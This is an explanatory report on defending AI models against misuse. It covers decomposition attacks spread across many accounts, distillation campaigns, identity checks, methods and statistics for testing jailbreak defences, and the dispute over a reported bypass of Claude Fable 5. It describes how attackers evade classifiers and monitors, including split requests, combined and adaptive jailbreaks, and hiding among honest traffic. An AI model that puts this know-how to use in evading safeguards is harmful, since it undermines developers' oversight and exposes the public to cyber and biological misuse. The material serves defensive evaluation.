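Tests of cross-account monitors can easily mislead. In Sun and colleagues' own data, every matched request began with the same 162 characters, which the attacker's original requests lacked, so a simple word-pattern classifier could separate the two almost perfectly. Once the researchers removed this shared text, none of the monitors' scores could reliably distinguish them. Anyone testing such a monitor should look for similar artefacts before believing a good result.

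Brown, Bhargav and colleagues provide evidence that real monitors can do better than this worst case. Their monitor scores each request and groups it with similar ones from all accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of distributed cyberattacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. The best monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 55% at the same false-positive rate.

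The monitor worked because the pieces of an attack still had features in common, and because the harmless conversations were mostly ordinary programming and web tasks. The test had little of the overlap between honest users' requests and the attacker's that makes the Johns Hopkins test so hard. The monitor's advantage also narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and its false-positive rate of 1.47% is too high for automatic blocking. The researchers say the monitor doesn't solve distributed misuse. It could still be useful for choosing cases to investigate.

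Research on distillation, a related problem, supports the same conclusion. In distillation, someone trains a model on another model's answers, and companies that do this without permission may spread their requests over thousands of accounts. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a service that can't link the accounts can detect a campaign from its requests only if the accounts look more coordinated than the most coordinated group of honest users that week. Such honest groups include students with the same homework and companies running the same script.

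If an honest group that looks just like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of α can detect the campaign at most α/π of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of ten, the maximum detection rate is 10%.

Khilar's detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the campaign's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive. A decomposition attack would probably be even harder to find, since it may need only a few requests, while the campaigns in these tests sent about 1,640 a week.

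### Synthetic tasks and the attacker's own model

The tasks in the experiment were small pieces of software with two to six parts, each with an automatic test. Software suits this kind of attack because the parts have clear boundaries and either work or don't. A laboratory project requires practical skill and can go wrong in ways that a program can't check, so someone with all the right answers may still fail.

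Real tasks may also share pieces, which helps the defender because blocking a shared piece then stops several tasks. In a model by Sun and colleagues, an ideal defender had to deny 17.5% of matched requests to stop every task when no pieces were shared, but only 13.4% when 80% of pieces were shared.

The researchers selected only tasks that an attacker could complete by splitting them, so the 100% success rate without a defence was guaranteed and doesn't show how many harmful tasks can be split. They excluded 229 of the 491 tasks they screened because at least one answer or the assembled program didn't work.

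They also excluded tasks that the attacker's model, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, could complete on its own. As open-weight models improve, fewer tasks will be beyond their ability, which leaves less misuse uplift for a monitor to prevent.

### Recognising established users

Defence works much better if honest users return under the same identity and attackers arrive under new ones. Sun and colleagues tested a rule that blocks the first request from any new group for one essential piece of each task. When each function's honest requests all came from one stable, recognisable group, the rule stopped every attack that made one attempt per piece and denied only 0.8% of matched requests. When every honest request also came from a new group, the same protection required denying 17.5%.

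A service can also apply the rule only some of the time. Suppose always applying it would deny a share v of matched requests. With an allowance of β, the service can apply the rule β/v of the time, and the attack success rate is 1 − β/v. With an allowance of 1%, attacks succeed 80% of the time if v is 5%, but if v is 1%, the service can always apply the rule and stop every first attempt.

In simulations with a range of groupings between these two extremes, the median attack success rate was 80% at a 1% denial rate, and it rose to 99% with sixteen attempts. Even in the case most favourable to the defender, two attempts raised the success rate from zero to 37% when every blocked retry was counted separately.

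A developer could restrict the most sensitive functions for new accounts and relax the restrictions as an account builds up a history. Most of the burden would fall on students and researchers with new accounts. An old account is also weak evidence of honesty if attackers can easily obtain one.

### Linking accounts and checking identity

Accounts that look separate often have something in common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. In one campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and had coordinated timing.

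That evidence comes from outside the text of the requests, so the two-worlds argument doesn't apply to it. But these were huge operations, averaging nearly 700 exchanges per account, and a small attack leaves far fewer traces. Anthropic also can't report on accounts it failed to link.

A service that has linked some of a campaign's accounts can look for the rest by searching for accounts with similar patterns. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign this way. The test assumed that the service knew how many accounts the campaign had and could set its thresholds perfectly, so a live service should expect to do worse.

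A service can also create new evidence. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, ordinary changes in traffic can't explain work that consistently moves after the slowdowns. In simulations, this method caught every campaign that reassigned its work. But it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, and it took twelve weeks.

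Identity checks are a more direct solution. If each person could have only one account, an attacker who wanted five would have to recruit four other people. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of ways to prove that someone is a real person, reported that applications built on language models typically verified only an email address. An email check does little to stop one person from opening many accounts.

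Some services now ask users to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also have to provide their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when it reviews an appeal. The page includes no figures for how many attackers or honest users fail the checks.

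Such checks exclude some honest people, including anyone whose only ID is digital. They also link a person's legal name to an account that may contain private questions. A personhood credential could reduce that loss of privacy by letting people prove they are real without saying who they are. To help against split requests, the credential system would also have to stop one person from using several credentials at the same service.

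Even a perfect identity check at sign-up doesn't prove who uses the account later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A service therefore needs to watch for changes in how a verified account is used and make stolen keys easy to cancel. Identity checks also can't reveal that several verified people are sharing answers.

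People setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so Anthropic strengthened verification for all three.

### Making new accounts costly

The analysis by Sun and colleagues leaves out the expense and effort of opening each new account, which may require a payment method, a phone number or an identity document. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), the paper that tested the account buffer, adds that opening accounts and switching between them may create detectable patterns.

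These costs matter most to attackers who need a great many answers. If a service limits how many requests each account can make, then, as *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) points out, the attacker's total can't exceed

number of accounts × limit per account

According to WDEZ, a radio station's news site, Anthropic said that a distillation campaign it attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, that volume would require about 30,000 accounts, which would cost about $600,000 at a hypothetical price of $20 each.

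A decomposition attack needs far fewer accounts. On the new task families in the Johns Hopkins experiment, attacks used about 3.5 accounts on average when there was no defence. At the same price, those accounts would cost $70, which wouldn't deter many people planning serious harm.

Closing an account after every blocked request doesn't make the attacker use many more accounts either. If an attack needs n pieces and a share r of attempts pass, the attacker uses n/r accounts on average. When attack requests look just like honest ones, r is also the share of honest requests that pass. With four pieces and 1% of requests denied, the average is 4.04 accounts instead of 4. To raise it to 40, the service would have to deny 90% of honest requests for those pieces.

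Account fees may be more useful when combined with account monitoring. An attacker who can't afford a new account for every piece of a split request has to put several pieces in one account, where a buffer can compare them. This matters most for long projects, such as a biological weapon that takes dozens of answers. A refundable deposit could work as well as a fee and cost honest users less, though it would still exclude people who couldn't spare the money.

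Well-funded groups can afford many accounts. Anthropic found one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. An attacker who needs only a few answers can pay such a network for those answers, so the price of an account is no obstacle. The network can also mix the attacker's requests with those of ordinary customers.

### Limiting what users can do with answers

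If a service can't tell who is combining answers, it can reduce the information available to combine. Sun and colleagues suggest several ways to do this but didn't test them.

Scoped authorisation gives each user only the capabilities that their approved work requires. An attacker who splits a request then needs one approval that covers every piece, or several approvals for different purposes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that developers decide which uses justify access to dual-use capabilities, then vet users as banks vet customers under "know-your-customer" rules. It also recommends penalties for people who let others use their registered accounts. The trusted-access programmes for biology already do part of this.

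An approval must be narrow in scope to make a difference. An approval for "cybersecurity research" might cover every piece of an attack, whereas an approval to test one company's systems would cover very few attacks on anyone else. However, narrow approvals take more staff time and delay honest users whose work changes direction.

Delayed verification means waiting for independent evidence before giving a user more access. A service might withhold a sensitive function until the owner of a computer system confirms that they asked for it to be tested. An attacker can't supply that evidence by rewording the request. But waiting makes the service much less useful for urgent work, such as responding to a break-in, and someone has to carry out the checks.

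Controlling how outputs are run is most promising for AI agents. The service could run a generated program in a sandbox it controls, limit which computers the program can contact, and return only the results, not the program. An attacker could then combine the pieces of an attack only where the service can observe them. Records of what the programs did would also provide evidence that the requests alone can't.

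Many programmers need the code itself, so a service could impose this only on its most dangerous functions. It also would not work for written knowledge, because anyone who reads an answer about chemistry can copy it down.

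## Testing a defence and reading its results

A developer who has combined several defences still has to test them, and a badly designed test can make almost any defence look strong. This table gives the steps for testing, the usual mistake at each step and how to recognise it.

| Step | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the harm and the attacker's resources | Testers attack whatever is easiest | Nobody can say beforehand which result would count as failure |
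| 2. Build harmful requests and matched harmless ones | The two sets differ in style as well as harm | A crude word-pattern classifier can separate them |
| 3. Fix the threshold on separate data | Developers adjust it after seeing the results | Recall falls or false positives rise on fresh data |
| 4. Test each attack family alone, then in combination | One average covers every attack | A low average hides one very high score |
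| 5. Let testers adapt to the defence | Testers only replay old attacks | Attack success jumps when someone tries a new one |
| 6. Score whether the answers are useful | Graders count every unblocked answer as a success | Experts find many of the "successes" worthless |
| 7. Report detection, false positives, effort and cost together | The developer publishes only the best figure | Recall appears without a false-positive rate |

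### Stating the harm and the attacker

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names three cyber scenarios that its safeguards must prevent: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI expects such attacks to take dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, so its tests focus on universal jailbreaks more than on tricks that work on one task.

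Because OpenAI states this reasoning, outsiders can check whether it applies to the attacks that concern them. For example, it doesn't apply to an attacker who needs only a few answers. The statement should also cover the attacker's time, money, accounts, second model and knowledge of the defence, since changing any of these can change the result.

### Choosing the requests

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 harmful requests that the team built for FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. The requests are split equally among chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, and half are technical requests with no stated motive. The team avoided requests that would be harmless without a sentence about intent, because a model that answers the shortened version may be behaving correctly.

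Two outside experts rated each technical request. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial uses. Testers should publish such disagreements, because if experts can't agree that a request is harmful, nobody can say whether a classifier was right to block it.

The leaderboard measures only resistance to jailbreaks, so a buyer would also need to test models on a matched set of harmless questions to detect one that refuses every question on these subjects.

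### How many harmless requests a test needs

Developers should set the threshold on one set of harmless requests and measure false positives on another, because a threshold partly fits the quirks of the data used to choose it. The second set also has to be large. If a classifier flags 10 of 10,000 requests in that set, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

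If the classifier flags none of n harmless requests, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3/n would flag at least one of n harmless requests about 95% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%, a developer therefore needs at least 6,000 harmless requests with no flags, and the result would apply only to requests of the same kind.

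### Separate attacks and combined ones

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports the results of 30 published attacks on ten models. Against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average, and half of them never worked. But an attack that relied on reconstruction succeeded 82% of the time, and one that used a report-style framing succeeded 51% of the time. An attacker who knew this would use the reconstruction attack, so 82% is a better measure of the risk from that attacker than the 9% average.

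Each type of attack also needs its own measure. Testers should count completed tasks when a task is split across requests, count requests that get through in at least one framing when testing framing, and report results at each length when testing long inputs.

Attackers combine techniques, and their skill in doing so makes a large difference. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

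| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Hand-picked combinations that were universal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone comparing defences should give the attackers the same number of queries against each, as *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) does. Otherwise the defence that testers attacked least may look strongest.

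### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks overstates its robustness. Developers have often trained their defences on those attacks or similar ones, so a good score may only show that the defence recognises attacks like those in its training data. Real attackers also adapt each attempt to how the defence responded to the last one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

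Persistence helps an attacker even if each new idea is unlikely to work. If each idea has an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who tries 200 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of finding at least one that does.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive prompt injection attacks on a small model. The defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40, taken from a subset they had identified as vulnerable.

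*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how two researchers made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation of a defence called Circuit Breakers. The new version succeeded every time on both released models, but it needed access to the models' internals, which users of a hosted service don't have.

Fixed and adaptive tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model, gave very different results. The 1,500 fixed attacks from Timm and colleagues produced no universal jailbreak. But OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers could adapt their attacks, found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours.

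Those testers had help that an ordinary attacker would lack. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they got live feedback on the classifiers' verdicts. Before FAR.AI ran its test, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks these testers reported, but the institute expects more red-teaming to find similar ones.

Giving testers this access still makes sense, because they have weeks to find weaknesses that attackers may have months or years to look for. A developer can run the test with and without inside information to learn how much the defence depends on secrecy.

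### Scoring answers for usefulness

If testers count a garbled answer as a success, the defence looks weaker than it is. The developer may then spend time blocking a harmless trick instead of an attack that gets more useful answers.

Some jailbreaks reduce a model's ability less than the one that left Claude Opus 4 barely better than guessing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested several attacks on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. The best, the automated attack that the AI Security Institute had published, evaded Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

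For agents, the most direct measure is whether the attacker completes the task. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated red-teaming, which used over 700,000 GPU-hours, and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% comes from one old attack that OpenAI had studied, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a new one.

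Graders of written answers make mistakes. Timm and colleagues had a language model score each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the original request and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. Measured against human labels on 600 answers, the model counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

A miss rate that high matters when an attack must score 75% to count as universal. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%. It would have to work on about 98% to reach 75%.

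Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the ranking of the models. Their evidence comes from Grok and Gemini, because the final human labels for the Claude and GPT models contained no successful jailbreaks, so nobody knows how often the grader would miss one on those models, which scored best. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

### Putting the results side by side

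These invented results for two defences show why a report needs all the main measures:

| Measure | Defence A | Defence B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests caught, fixed attacks | 99% | 95% |
| Harmful requests caught, adaptive attacks | 60% | 85% |
| Ordinary harmless requests flagged | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Specialists' harmless requests flagged | 4% | 12% |
| Expert time to the first universal jailbreak | 3 hours | 40 hours |
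| Added running cost | 1% | 10% |

B is much harder to break than A, but it costs more and blocks three times as many specialists, so it would suit a service that can verify specialists and give them separate access. Someone who saw only the results for fixed attacks and ordinary traffic would choose A.

Developers seldom publish all of this. OpenAI reports that its monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set, but it gives no false-positive rate. It also says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That increase could come from a better classifier or a lower threshold, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can interfere with harmless use.

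### What Anthropic's red-team counts can establish

Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's oldest classifier design and one in its newest. The number found per query fell by almost three-quarters, but counts this small vary a lot by chance.

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of finding exactly k is

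P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

A 95% interval contains the values of λ that fit the count reasonably well. At the upper end, there is a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the observed one or lower, and at the lower end, the same chance of a count as high or higher. For a count of 1, the upper end is 5.57, because e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57) ≈ 0.025. The lower end is about 0.025. Dividing both by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives the interval for the newest system.

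| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is real, so a direct comparison of the oldest and newest systems is useful. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in these two systems combined, and the newest received 22% of the queries sent to the pair. If both were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of being in the newest system, and that system would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The counts therefore don't establish that the newest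 system is more robust than the oldest, let alone how the systems in between rank.

If the measured rates were exactly right, Anthropic would need roughly a million queries on each of the two systems to have a good chance of confirming the difference. The newest system received about a fifth that many.

The intervals understate the uncertainty because red-team queries aren't independent. Someone who finds one weakness may submit several variations of it, and thousands of failed queries may all be versions of one bad idea. If the 13 vulnerabilities came from only four separate ideas, the evidence about the oldest system would be much weaker than if all 13 were independent.

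Effort also varied between the campaigns, and a query from an expert isn't equivalent to one from a script. Sending many low-effort queries that fail lowers the success rate without making the system safer.

Anthropic counted queries only from users whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time. A stricter classifier moves more users over that threshold and adds their queries to the total, so its vulnerability rate could fall even if attackers found just as many weaknesses. The rule could also exclude queries from a skilled attacker who rarely triggers the classifier.

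### How long experts need

Expert time is often easier to interpret than a rate per query because it more directly reflects the effort an attack requires. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. They broke the first model using a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the second.

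Reported times for getting past cybersecurity safeguards in 2026 are still measured in hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, says the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

| System | Domain | Expert time | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes | Publicly known weakness |
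| Model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | New attack |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot, 2026 | Cyber | About 6 hours | Press report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | Inside information about the safeguards |

Defences have improved most clearly in biology, on the best-defended systems. The cyber figures come from a different domain and from testers with different access, so they don't show that progress has since stopped. The AI Security Institute often finds jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, and it thinks a developer's investment in safeguards matters more than the model's capability. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

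A novice would probably take far longer to find a working attack than these experts, who have years of practice. But once an expert publishes an attack, a novice may need only minutes to copy it, so the time taken to discover it is a poor guide to how long the defence will stop people afterwards.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests safeguards. Anthropic thanks CAISI for red-teaming versions of its classifiers but does not say how long CAISI's experts needed.

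### When testers find no universal jailbreak

The rule of three also gives an upper limit on the success rate when a search finds nothing. Anthropic's red-teamers sent 198,000 queries to the newest system and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. On the same assumptions as before, the true rate is probably below 3 in 198,000, or one per 66,000 queries. An equally skilled attacker who could send several hundred thousand queries might therefore still find such a jailbreak.

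FAR.AI's random search could have missed many universal jailbreaks. None of the 1,000 random combinations it tested was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that would work is probably below 0.3%. But the 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of those is more than 300,000. The estimate also doesn't cover attacks outside this collection, and the grader may have missed some successes.

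*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) converts such results into the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search: about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for the two models that resisted. The last figure is a minimum for someone who has FAR.AI's tools and searches the same way, and a more skilled attacker could spend less. It also depends on what the developer charges. If two models each survive the same 1,000 attempts and one costs twice as much to query, its minimum will be twice as high, even though the testers have learned the same thing about both.

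When testers find no universal jailbreak, that result depends on their skill, methods, time and access. It is useful evidence that less capable attackers using similar methods would struggle, but it doesn't show that no jailbreak exists. It also provides almost no evidence about split requests, because an attacker who splits a request may never need a universal jailbreak.

The result also applies only to the version the testers attacked. FAR.AI's published results for Fable 5 date from mid-July 2026. Anthropic relaxed the model's biology safeguards in August, so testers would have to repeat the biology test to learn whether the current version is as hard to break.

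## Responding to a reported bypass

Someone may find a new way past a model's safeguards after release, however well the developer tested it. Anthropic faced two such claims within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It disputed a researcher's public claim to have broken the safeguards. A separate report from Amazon led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic took it offline for nearly three weeks.

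### The public claim

By June 11, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by combining several types of attack, according to the Japanese news report *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (@IT, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed only a small part of this. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said Fable 5 had produced some of the published answers, but these contained only general information from public sources. It said the other answers hadn't come from Fable 5. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. Neither news report includes an independent test of the claim, and @IT reported no evidence that anyone had used Fable 5 in a real cyberattack.

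Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic said the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers. That distinction is fair, but the argument about public information is weaker against split requests. In a decomposition attack, each answer is meant to look general and harmless, so a reviewer who checks the answers one at a time could dismiss an attack that worked. The reviewer has to combine the answers and test whether the result completes a harmful task. SecurityWeek doesn't report whether Anthropic did this.

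### The Amazon report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic before contacting the government, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

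| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its findings |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, about 5:20 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
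| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

People close to the events disagree about who was at fault. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies had called senior officials. An official said the administration spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

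Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought the government had overreacted. After reading the Amazon report, which Anthropic shared with her, she said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence from the government. The company argued that recalling models over findings like these would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

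The think-tank analysis *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026) blames the lack of a process. The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before and had no standing procedure for reproducing a jailbreak and judging its severity. A 90-minute deadline also leaves little time to do either. If the danger is serious enough, a temporary block may be right before anyone has finished checking, but officials then need to explain the concern well enough for the developer to investigate it.

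### Comparing the finding with weaker models

Anthropic began its triage by checking what other models could do. Many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The bypass therefore gave an attacker little or no extra help with misuse on those tasks.

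This comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do. Suppose a technique gets a strong model to find ten flaws that a weaker model can also find. The uplift on those ten is zero. If it also gets the strong model to find six of ten harder flaws, and the weaker model finds none, the uplift on those is 60 percentage points. A triage team should therefore try the technique on tasks that weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but doesn't describe tests on harder tasks or give success rates for the comparison.

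The weaker models also need the same starting point, because a model may easily confirm a flaw that testers point out even if it couldn't find that flaw in a large program on its own.

### Whether the behaviour lay in the safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

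A safety margin can keep harmful requests blocked despite a weak jailbreak. Suppose a classifier gives clearly harmful requests a score of at least 0.9, but the service blocks everything that scores 0.5 or higher. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.3, a probably harmless request that scored 0.7 falls to 0.4 and gets through, but a harmful request that scored 0.9 falls to 0.6 and is still blocked. With a threshold of 0.9, the harmful request would have gotten through too. The margin fails if a jailbreak lowers scores by more than 0.4. The margin also blocks more requests from honest users.

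After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
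| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, investigating a break-in | Allow, although the margin causes some mistaken blocks |

Most of Amazon's finding fits the low-risk category, because other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The exploit is harder to place, because writing exploits is on the high-risk list and Anthropic says it blocks models from generating them automatically. The demonstration may have been trivial, but under Anthropic's categories it seems to fall outside the safety margin. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and its later account added the exploit.

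If a developer waits until it receives a report to decide where the margin ends, it can too easily explain away the bypass. Publishing the categories in advance lets outsiders check the decision.

### Narrow and universal bypasses

Finally, Anthropic's triage assessed how much else the technique would unblock. A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, depends on the details of one question or context. Anthropic divides narrow jailbreaks into minor ones, which reach only the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous behaviour, and harmful ones, which unblock something specific that the safeguards need to stop. It classified all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor.

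*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on the security blog Schneier on Security, makes no such distinction and says that someone bypassed the restriction within days. That is a fair criticism of any promise that the safeguards would hold completely, but Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

Anthropic also said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's own report on the model, one of its testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak covered too few tasks to count as universal. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the companies drafting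 a shared severity scale also want a standard definition of "universal jailbreak".

A bypass with a narrow scope does less harm, but it can still be serious. For example, a technique that works on a single program could be an emergency if the flaw is new and the program runs on millions of computers.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that very rarely the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

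The figure comes from testing against one known, fixed technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations. Even with that technique, someone who keeps retrying may eventually get through, unless the same requests fail every time.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that in its announcement.

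Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure. A developer can measure this cost by running the same n harmless requests through the old and new classifiers. If the new one blocks b requests that the old one allowed, and allows c that the old one blocked, then

change in false-positive rate = (b − c) / n

with a 95% margin of error of roughly 2√(b + c) / n when the change is small. Suppose that of 100,000 harmless coding requests, the new classifier blocks 180 that the old one allowed and allows 30 that the old one blocked. The false-positive rate has risen by 0.15 percentage points, give or take 0.03. On a service with ten million such requests a day, that would be about 15,000 more mistaken blocks daily.

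The security benefit of the patch seems small by comparison, because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who wanted only those results would lose almost nothing. The patch could still be useful if the technique would also have worked on harder tasks, and it probably helped persuade the government to lift the controls.

Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August, and by September it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Users of the newer model can probably do some of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass for in June.

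### The proposed severity scale

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic still describes it as an early draft.

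Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on
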